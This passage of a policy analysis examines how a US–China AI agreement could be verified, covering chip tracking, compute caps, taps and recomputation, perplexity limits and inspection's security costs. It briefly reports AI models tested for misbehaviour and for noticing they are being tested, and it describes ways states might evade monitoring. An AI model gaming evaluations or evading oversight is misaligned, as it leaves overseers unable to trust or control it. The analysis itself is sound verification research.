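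A treaty inspector would also want to know about those chips. If each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed assumed earlier for a training cap, 100,000 of them could do almost 9 × 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days. The bill therefore shows that some hawks accept part of the technical case for verification. They think chips can be tracked well enough to be useful, and they are willing to make American companies do the tracking.

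Hawks' support for the Chip Security Act doesn't show that they would accept an AI agreement with China. The United States can pass the Act without asking China for anything or promising anything in return. Reports on chip locations would go to American companies and officials, and China would learn nothing about American data centres. The bill also wouldn't cover chips that Huawei designs and makes in China, which a treaty would have to count.

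A mutual limit would also require the United States to share some information with China. A congressman might support location checks on chips in Shenzhen but oppose reporting the location of chips in Virginia to anyone connected with Beijing. The Reagan administration backed away from "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1987 for much the same reason.

The only question at the hearing about making American companies submit to outside checks came from another Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, who asked whether third-party verification should be mandatory for some high-risk uses of AI. Clark thought it was too early to require even these domestic checks and wanted government and industry to agree on the tests first. No Republican took up Khanna's idea.

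A simple way to find out how far support for location checks extends would be to ask the sponsors of the Chip Security Act whether they would let a neutral body receive the same location reports from American data centres if it also received them from Chinese ones. Sponsors who said yes would be some way toward accepting a verified agreement. Better tracking technology alone would not persuade those who refused, though they might have good security reasons for refusing.

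### Converts who were worried already

Advocates can point to people like Jeremie Harris, who distrusts China but still talks about a verifiable treaty. His case shows that the two views are compatible, but not that verification changed his mind, since he already believed that advanced AI was dangerous and came to the treaty by ruling out worse options.

Interviewing only converts would exaggerate the effect of verification, even if they all answered honestly. Imagine 100 hawks, of whom 20 fear losing control of AI. No hawk would accept a deal without inspection, and good inspection would win over half of the 20 and none of the other 80. All ten converts would truthfully say that they needed inspection, but it would have changed the minds of only 10 per cent of hawks.

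Suppose that a serious accident leaves 40 of the other 80 afraid of losing control. The number of converts then rises from 10 to 30 if inspection is available, and stays at zero if it isn't. In this invented example, every conversion requires inspection, but 20 of the 30 also require the accident. An advocate with limited time might therefore do better to show hawks evidence of the danger than to describe another monitoring device.

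Politicians also have electoral reasons to change position. *The Politics of Risking Peace* (Schultz 2005) models two countries trying to learn whether they can cooperate, while voters in one choose between a more hawkish and a less hawkish party. Goldfien cites this work for the point that diplomacy can help a hawkish party by moving it toward the centre. A Republican who endorsed an AI agreement before an election might sincerely praise its inspections while mainly responding to the polls.

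### What would be more convincing

None of the experiments or treaty comparisons described here varied only verification. The poll Salvador cited on an AI deal with China doesn't show whether verification matters either, because its question didn't mention the possibility of cheating.

A better survey would describe one specific limit, such as a cap on the size of training runs, and state that American companies would have to obey it too. A randomly chosen half of the respondents would read that each country's inspectors could check the other's data centres, and the rest would read that each country had only promised to comply. The pollster would need about 800 Republicans to reliably detect a ten-point difference among them. Testing whether inspection matters more when a dove proposes the deal would take roughly four times as many, because it requires comparing two differences.

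Such a survey would still measure voters, who may not matter much. Just before the Senate voted on New START, a Pew survey found that 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. If senators take their lead from a few specialists, as they did with Nunn, a dozen well-chosen interviews with congressional staff and former officials might be more informative than thousands of answers from the public. Before showing interviewees any particular system, the interviewer would have to ask what checks they required, so that they couldn't raise their demands afterwards.

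The most persuasive evidence would be an official who opposed an AI agreement on the record, later supported one, and named a specific improvement in verification as the reason. The evidence would be stronger if the danger, the president and the other terms had stayed the same in the meantime, and if switching hurt the official politically. George Shultz's change of mind about the nuclear test ban came fairly close, though he had no vote on it.

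## What can be checked in AI development today

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg consider meaningful verification of AI almost impossible, and Jeremie Harris, who would like a treaty, calls it very hard. Whether they are right depends on what inspectors would have to check. For example, a treaty could have a single rule that bans any training run above a set size unless the developer declares it and lets the other side monitor it.

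Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's AI laws. At the speed assumed earlier, 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a developer would need about 11,600 chips running at full speed for a hundred days to reach the limit. In practice it would need more, because chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for one another.

To enforce the rule, each government has to know where the other's large data centres are, how many chips they hold, what the chips are doing, and whether anyone has left a site off the list. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which describes six "layers" of verification. Any one layer could in principle verify compliance on its own if governments built it fully. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips,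 and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect a determined government could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people need much less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Shih and colleagues instead sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. An inspector's visit, a calculation that someone else can repeat, and monitoring equipment in a data centre are natural examples of the three. They too find that some methods are more mature than others.

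### Finding the data centres and counting the chips

Large data centres are the easiest to check, because most of their owners aren't trying to hide them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that companies like to announce them. They also use a lot of electricity. One H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 11,600 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. Satellites can photograph such a site during construction, and its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to disguise. Scher is much less sure that anyone could find small sites.

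Satellites can't count the chips inside a building, so inspectors have to go in. Governments could start these inspections immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Scher and Thiergart (2024) for MIRI, the group behind the draft superintelligence treaty. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would need permission to enter, but no new technology.

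Counting chips may be enough at a small site. A thousand chips would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so an inspector visiting twice a year would have plenty of warning. A site with 100,000 chips could reach that total in less than 12 days. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, and according to AI Frontiers they schedule their visits by estimating how long a country would need to make enough uranium for a bomb. No practical schedule of visits would be frequent enough for the largest data centres, so monitoring there has to be continuous.

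Chips could also report where they are. A chip would answer a signal from a server at a known location, and the server would time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, and that chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method.

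Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few factories make them. Scher guesses that about three factories make nearly all of the chips' main processing parts, and inspectors could record everything that leaves those factories. China's own chip factories would also need inspectors, however small their share of world output.

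Chips that companies already own are harder to account for. The treaty Scher described would cover any collection of chips equivalent to at least eight H100s, which together cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000. He hopes that few individuals own that many and that most companies would obey an order to declare them. A hawk would say that this assumes the Chinese government wants companies to obey the order. Scher suggests that foreign inspectors could check how each country enforces its own order, but admits that this would be difficult.

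The chip count also has to be very accurate. If a country has a million chips and inspectors miss 1 per cent, those 10,000 chips could perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days, almost enough for a forbidden training run.

### Telling what the chips are doing

Inspectors at Votkinsk could look for physical differences between missiles, but according to AI Frontiers, computations leave no physical trace, so someone has to record them as they run. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are more concerned that nobody can yet measure whether an AI system will cause harm, which is harder to check than the size of a training run.

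Power meters provide the simplest record. They show whether the chips are busy and roughly how much work they could be doing. Inspectors can compare these readings with what the operator has declared. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify the kind of work if a government tried to disguise it.

Another approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. During training, the chips repeatedly exchange updates to the model. For a model with a trillion adjustable values, at two bytes each, every set of updates is about two terabytes, while the answer to a customer's question takes up a few kilobytes. Inspectors could therefore let a group of 128 chips communicate freely but give the group only a slow connection to everything else. The group could still serve customers, but could not contribute much to a large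 training run.

Scher and Thiergart consider this limit especially promising, partly because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. But developers are learning to train with much less communication. Inspectors would have to tighten the limit as those methods improved, and eventually it would interfere with ordinary use.

Chips could also record their own work or block forbidden jobs. Some already have features that could help, such as a start-up check that nobody has altered their software. AI Frontiers describes a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A secure processor beside each AI chip would monitor the data going in and out, block any job that broke the agreed rules, and disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside the chips could eventually leave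 the smallest margin of error of any method. But the government under inspection owns the chips and can take them apart in private, and each country would worry about what the other's suppliers had put into them.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of this technology in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods in their survey to need years of research. Those two years have passed, but the estimate assumed a serious effort, which governments have not made.

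### Taps and recomputation

Recomputation means re-running a sample of a data centre's recorded work to check that it was what the operator declared. American inspectors could use it to check a Chinese data centre, for example. Naci Cankaya proposes a detailed system in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, and asks readers to find mistakes in it. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simplified account.

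1. An optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, copies the light signals that pass through the data centre's cables. One copy goes to a small American device inside the building.
2. The device turns each piece of data into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing anything in the data would change the hash completely, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
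3. Only the hashes leave the building. The Chinese operator checks each one on the way out, so the device cannot smuggle out secrets. The operator also stores the original data and supplies a list of what each piece was.
4. Later, the Americans choose some of the hashes at random and ask to see the work behind them.
5. The operator takes the original input and the model into a sealed room in the data centre, where each country's computers repeat the calculation.
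6. If the result has the same hash as before and the work was permitted, a signed message saying so leaves the room. Everything else stays inside.

The order of the steps makes cheating difficult. The Americans have the hashes before anyone knows which ones they will choose, so the operator can't invent an innocent explanation afterwards. Each country also uses its own computers, so nobody has to design a chip that both would trust. Harack and colleagues describe a workable scheme with similar parts, combining purpose-built monitoring equipment with a separate data centre that both sides have verified.

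Cankaya wants to build the system from parts already on sale, install it within weeks or months, and keep its cost below 10 per cent, and ideally below 1 per cent, of that of the hardware it monitors. Guards, cameras and regular inspections would still have to protect the cables and devices, because an operator who could send data around the splitter would leave no record of it.

Even an honest operator may fail a check. AI chips round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result. If that changes a single word of the model's answer, the hash no longer matches. If one honest calculation in 10,000 failed for reasons like this, 300 checks a day would produce about one false alarm a month. Cankaya therefore wants both governments to agree beforehand how to investigate a mismatch. Otherwise they might treat every fault as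 cheating, or a cheat might excuse every violation as a fault.

Cankaya's design is also better suited to checking a model that is answering questions than one in training. Answering a question is a self-contained task that a few computers can repeat. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model for long stretches between saved copies, so repeating one stretch might occupy the whole data centre. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that newer training methods could help because they divide the work among groups of chips that work separately for longer, but these methods also weaken limits on communication.

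The rule could still work if little training is repeated. An operator might show that its chips were used nearly all the time to answer customers' requests, leaving too little unexplained time for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. This accounting becomes harder as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, because producing millions of attempts looks much like serving customers.

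### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a fraction *f* of the recorded work breaks the rule, that inspectors choose *n* pieces at random, and that they always recognise a violation when they see one. The chance that every check misses is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *n* random checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/*n* of the recorded work breaks the rule. That limit is 1 per cent after 300 clean checks and 0.03 per cent after 10,000. If inspectors recognised only half of the violations they saw, they would need twice as many checks for the same assurance.

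*If you can't trust then verify* points out that the number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, which is true when inspectors care about the fraction of work that breaks the rule. But a training cap is a fixed amount of work, so a bigger site needs more checks. In a hundred days, a site with 100,000 chips can perform 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations. One per cent of that is 8.6 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of the cap, so 300 checks would be plenty. If the cap were 10²⁵ operations, the same 300 checks could miss most of a forbidden run.

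Inspectors could easily make more checks, however. At 300 a day, they would make 30,000 over the hundred days, enough to limit violations to 0.01 per cent of the work, or less than 10²³ operations. The hawk discussed earlier needed a 97 per cent chance of catching China in time. If 1 per cent of the recorded work broke the rule, about 350 checks would provide that chance, compared with 300 for a 95 per cent chance.

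The sampling rule applies only to recorded work, so it cannot detect data that bypassed the taps, chips that nobody connected to them, or a data centre that inspectors don't know exists.

### The pilots of 2026

Amodo is testing taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Its pilot includes DiFR, a method for comparing an AI model's output with a re-run when small rounding differences prevent an exact match. The firm is also working on other parts of the problem, such as power analysis and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped.

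The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the monitoring. The red team, not Lucid, controls the test plan and publishes its results even when they are bad for the technology. This is a good arrangement because engineers who test their own device may not try very hard to break it.

Amodo's article on the two projects explains how they work but reports no results. The projects show that engineers can assemble the equipment, but not yet that it would catch a government breaking an agreement. The most useful results would be how often a red team gets forbidden work past the monitors and how often permitted work sets off an alarm. Even good results would leave open whether the equipment works at scale, since a rack holds dozens of chips and a run at the cap would use more than ten thousand.

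Amodo has also asked companies and governments to say which claims they most want to check. Engineers might prove that a group of chips is only serving customers, that it is running a particular model that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data. Different claims need different equipment, so engineers may build the wrong tools while diplomats put off discussing limits.

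### The sites nobody declared

A government that wanted to cheat would use the route least likely to expose it. If inspectors would catch 97 per cent of violations at declared data centres but only half of those at secret ones, the government would build a secret one, so a China hawk should put the chance of detection at 50 per cent. Better recomputation at declared centres would not raise that figure.

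Tracking chips is the main protection against secret sites, because a hidden data centre must obtain thousands of them. New chips will be easier to track if inspectors have access to the factories. Chips that disappeared before a treaty took effect are a bigger problem. Those reportedly smuggled into China in 2024 would be enough for eight forbidden training runs in a hundred days. Missing chips will become less useful as they wear out and newer chips outperform them, so the danger is greatest in a treaty's first years.

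Most other protections depend on people. Scher's proposed treaty includes challenge inspections, which a government could demand if it suspected a secret site. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and they could expose a hidden site as easily as a false record at a declared one. But Baker and colleagues say the programmes' value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Dodge and Hochberg would expect few whistleblowers in China. Intelligence agencies are already looking for secret sites, though a government that finds one may not want to reveal how.

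A secret project of about 10²⁶ operations would need as much electricity as a town, thousands of chips and many staff, any of which could reveal it. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how likely detection would be. It would be much less likely for a project that needed only a tenth as many chips.

### A limit that ages

Compute is convenient to inspect, but it is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish said that recent gains had come largely from better algorithms and that a threshold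 of 10²⁶ had failed to cover the Hugging Face incident. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ as the threshold for regulating large American developers.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest ones may have used more. That is a reasonable caution about the present, but it doesn't change the direction.

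If negotiators lowered the cap to 10²⁵, every inspection problem described above would get harder. A developer would need about 1,160 chips for a hundred days instead of 11,600, and the site would use as much electricity as a village. A data centre with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in about 28 hours. The 10,000 chips that inspectors overlooked in a country with a million could complete eight runs in a hundred days. Eventually the forbidden run would be small enough to hide among ordinary business computing.

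Compute is still scarce and valuable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Governments could therefore limit the total compute a company uses for AI research. Inspectors would count the same chips as before, but they would have to distinguish research from serving customers, a distinction that taps and recomputation are meant to check.

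### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has suggested measuring the model instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by the company's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage it has not seen, and at each point the model gives a probability, *p*, to the piece of text that comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, so a lower value means better prediction. If the model always gave the correct piece a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69.

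Pachocki reported log-perplexities for OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. Its best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. He expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. He says developers should agree on limits that none will cross until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for successive limits of this kind, with safeguards required before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

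Diplomats would have little time to act. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's score had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the score would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after OpenAI's November model and 0.68 after four months.

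One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute cap is that it would not become looser as algorithms improved. A developer that found a way to train a better predictor with less compute would reach the limit sooner.

Kaplan (2026) answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but gave three reasons why perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. It covers only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers could easily manipulate it. A limit on the first stage would also encourage them to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

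OpenAI's models support Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, gives almost the same log-perplexity for GPT-4o and o1, about 0.904, and a barely lower 0.902 for o3. But on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a log-perplexity of 0.876 and an ability score of 137. A rule against models with a log-perplexity below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also concludes from OpenAI's data that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after the first stage of training.

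How easily a measure can be manipulated matters most for a treaty between rivals. A perplexity limit forbids scores that are too good, so a cheater would want its model to look worse than it is. A score shows only the minimum a model can do, so a bad score doesn't show that the model is weak. Kaplan explains that developers could raise perplexity in several ways without hurting the finished product or customers noticing. By contrast, making a model look weak on tests of practical ability means either selling a worse product or lying about the results.

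Kaplan's evidence that more reinforcement learning is riskier is weaker. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, those with a stronger first stage misbehaved less often. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misbehaviour, and the strongest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Fable 5.2 has a published loss (another name for log-perplexity) of 0.237, which looks far better than Astra's 0.761, though the two models are close on the index of ability. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic divides text into smaller pieces, which makes each one easier to predict, and that the companies haven't agreed on a common test passage. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for the size of the pieces isn't difficult. For a treaty,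 the two governments would also need a passage that neither country's developers had trained on, and proof that the tested model was the one the developer was using. That would take something like the sealed room in Cankaya's design.

Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. These indicators would probably measure the danger better than a compute cap, but most of them are much harder for a foreign government to check than the number of chips.

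### Which promises could be checked

Verification technology mostly lets governments enforce more precise rules. With access and political will, they could already enforce a blunt rule, such as switching off the largest groups of chips, because inspectors can see whether machines are running. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Taps, recomputation and secure chips would let the same data centres keep serving customers while proving that they were not training a forbidden model. Dodge and Hochberg are therefore roughly right about precise rules today, but wrong about blunt rules at known sites.

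The blunt rules cost much more, since a data centre earns nothing while it is switched off. Anyone who wants to promise only what the other side can check would have to accept that cost now, or settle for exchanging lists and counting chips until the better tools are ready.

The table assumes that both governments admit inspectors. "After development work" covers methods that researchers can describe but have not shown to work against a determined government.

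| Commitment | How to check it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every large data centre | Satellites, power use, visits | Now |
| Keep declared chips where they are | Counting and cameras | Now |
| Switch off the largest groups of chips | Inspectors and power meters | Now |
| Use certain chips only to serve customers | Limits on communication between chips, taps, recomputation | After development work |
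| Train nothing above the cap at known sites without declaring it | Taps, recomputation, secure chips | After development work |
| Release only models that have passed agreed tests | Hashes to identify the model, tests in a sealed room | After development work, and only as good as the tests |
| Keep no large undeclared sites | Chip tracking, intelligence, challenge inspections | Partly now; better once inspectors can track chips from the factory |
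| Keep no small or scattered undeclared sites | Whistleblowers and luck | No known reliable method |
| Stop research on better training methods | Interviews and whistleblowers | No known reliable method |
| Build no model that could escape control | Tests give hints but not proof | No known method |

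## What inspection gives away, and whether both governments would accept it

An inspector who enters a data centre to check compliance with a training cap may also learn how its owner has connected the chips, how often they fail, and who else uses them. A rival could use all of this in an AI race or a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), Coe and Vaynman argue that this problem, more than the fear of cheating, explains why countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

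### Enough access, but not too much

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals would both gain by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat in secret, but a government can prove its honesty by letting in enough inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection had no drawbacks, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. This is because a country that sees the cheating at once is no worse off than it would be without a deal.

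The inspecting country may also learn something that helps it fight. A deal therefore needs enough access that cheating would probably be caught, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather break the deal and exploit what it has learned. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If catching cheating takes more access than the inspected country can safely give, there will be no deal, even though both countries would prefer one to an arms race.

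Iraq is their most striking example. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the security service that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to go there because the same service also hid the weapons programmes. But Washington was trying to have Saddam overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to refuse them access. Senior American officials took his refusal as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Hawks could make the same mistake if they treat a Chinese refusal of inspections as an admission of guilt.

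Governments hide weakness as well as strength. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had found out, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. By contrast, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies could see them under construction.

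The model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that enough access would expose any cheating. Nobody knows a reliable way to find small, scattered AI sites, however many inspectors a government lets in. Coe and Vaynman also claim that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because the trade-off is usually severe. That seems too strong. In 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a full test ban because they wanted to keep testing.

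### Where data centres fit

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 technologies by two features. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. When this is hard, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, each inspection reveals more about other military and economic activities.

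| | Few other uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

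Nuclear inspectors need close access because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Governments tolerate this access because an enrichment plant reveals little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal trade secrets from their nuclear industry, but they raised no wider military objection.

Satellites became harder to limit by treaty as they became more useful. In the 1960s they had few uses, and American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon. By the late 1970s armies and businesses relied on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures needed for verification could "create an unacceptable risk".

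Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military uses are hard to recognise, and they expect AI to be one of them. An inspector would have to examine a military AI system's software to learn its purpose, and examining it might expose many other systems. They suggest regulating what countries do with AI instead, but then nobody could respond to a violation until the damage was done.

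This conclusion is about limits on military AI. But a cap on training applies to civilian and military models alike, so inspectors don't need to know what a model is for. They still have to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same chips, which is difficult but probably easier than working out a model's purpose from its code.

Data centres do worse on integration because, as Daley points out, one group of chips may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the military. Governments could reduce the problem by confining the largest training runs to sites that do no secret government work. Those sites would resemble nuclear plants, hard to interpret but fairly isolated. However, inspectors would also want to know that nobody was conducting forbidden runs in military data centres. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar difficulty with the Iran deal,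 which provided close monitoring of enrichment plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because access might have given the United States targets for a future war.

### The cost of being inspected

The formula for when a government accepts a deal can include this problem. As before, *G* is the gain from mutual restraint, *q* the chance that the other side cheats, *L* the loss if nobody catches it in time, and *d* the chance that somebody does. Let *S*(*d*) be the harm from what the other side learns through inspection. It grows with *d* because inspection is mutual, so the United States has to show more of itself in order to see more of China. The government accepts if

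*G* − (1 − *d*)*qL* − *S*(*d*) ≥ 0

These numbers are again invented for illustration. The hawk for whom *G* is 3, *q* is 0.9 and *L* is 10 accepted a deal once *d* reached about 0.67. If *S* is 2*d*², the same hawk needs a *d* of about 0.81, because inspection now has to prevent enough cheating to make up for what it gives away. If *S* is 4*d*², no level of checking is enough, because even perfect detection would leave a gain of 3 against a loss of 4 from the inspection itself.

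Squaring *d* assumes that the first, simplest checks give away little, which is plausible because companies already announce most of their large data centres. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the leading companies in both countries probably already understand industry-wide technical measures, such as how computing power relates to ability, so sharing them would hardly change the balance. Exchanging lists of data centres should therefore give away little, but recording what the chips do could give away much more.

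### How doubt and secrecy feed each other

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. Suppose two countries agree to declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Each fears spying, so each restricts what the monitors can see, which leaves doubt about compliance. Politicians and officials whose approval the agreement needs then cite that doubt and demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying. Whether the checks are strict enough is a political decision, as Gallagher argued about nuclear testing, so no measurement can settle it.

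Better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach if it increases the fear of exposure more than it reduces the fear of cheating. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in a data centre's records can also extract other information from them. Even a series of bare compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a pattern of failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. An analyst could combine these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research. The inspected country also has to worry about what a future AI system might find in data that its rival stores today.

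The feedback is plausible but not inevitable. In 1987 it ran the other way when Washington lowered its demands after seeing what "anytime, anywhere" inspections would expose at home. Coe and Vaynman add that American negotiators found a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments decided they could safely reveal more than they had thought.

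### Checks that reveal only compliance

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment should separate the answer to the compliance question from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to verify what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore what they see would not be enough.

Cryptographers have worked on this problem for decades. As Lawfare explains, one country could run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, along with proof that it had used the right program and data. Dong, too, says that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights (the values it learned in training) or its data.

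That is true in principle, but the strongest proofs are slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a single answer can take hundreds of seconds for a model with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds each, a machine working on one proof at a time would complete 288 a day, and leading AI companies answer far more questions than that.

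Anchuri and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. The operator commits to a record of the whole calculation by publishing a hash of it, then reveals only a few entries, chosen along random paths from the answer back to the question. The method relies on different models leaving different traces, so it offers statistical confidence, whereas a full proof would offer near certainty. It also reveals a little of the calculation.

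Engineers have other ways to limit disclosure while full proofs remain impractical. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on re-running work in a sealed room in the meantime. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the link between a data centre's groups of chips and the outside world, so monitors don't have to watch each chip. Neither design requires the two countries to trust the same processor.

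Methods for limiting what inspections leak have had little testing. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but says this does not show that a whole treaty's monitoring could withstand a hostile state. Baker and colleagues, whose study of verification methods makes confidentiality a central requirement, also say that many of the technologies are unbuilt or have not been stress-tested. Even if a filter worked perfectly, intelligence agencies would still combine the answers it let through with whatever they learned elsewhere.

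Countries could also reveal less by agreeing to a broader ban. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the great powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and watched from outside for violations, though the economic cost would have been enormous. Switching off the largest groups of AI chips would have a similar advantage, because inspectors would learn nothing from an idle data centre about how a laboratory trains its models.

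Another possibility is a neutral inspector who sees everything and reports only whether each country has complied. Both countries would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated the inspections, as American spies did in Iraq. There is little precedent for this between two rivals. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 61 ways of checking compliance with two-party arms agreements and found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of them.

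### What Beijing might accept

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, concedes that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop an agreement before technical limits do. Beijing does not appear to have said publicly whether it would let foreign inspectors into its data centres, so estimates of its position have to rely on indirect evidence.

Dong's article is encouraging up to a point. It puts verification before trust and says that AI verification should assume that states will try to cheat. But Dong also complains that American institutions write most of the safety standards for models built by American companies. In this view, terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that shut out competitors and give export controls "a respectable name". Dong wants continuous checks that both countries design together.

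Dong mentions on-site inspection as a Cold War method, but for AI the article recommends replicable third-party tests, records that nobody can secretly alter, and cryptographic proofs. A Chinese company could supply all of these without letting an American official into its data centre.

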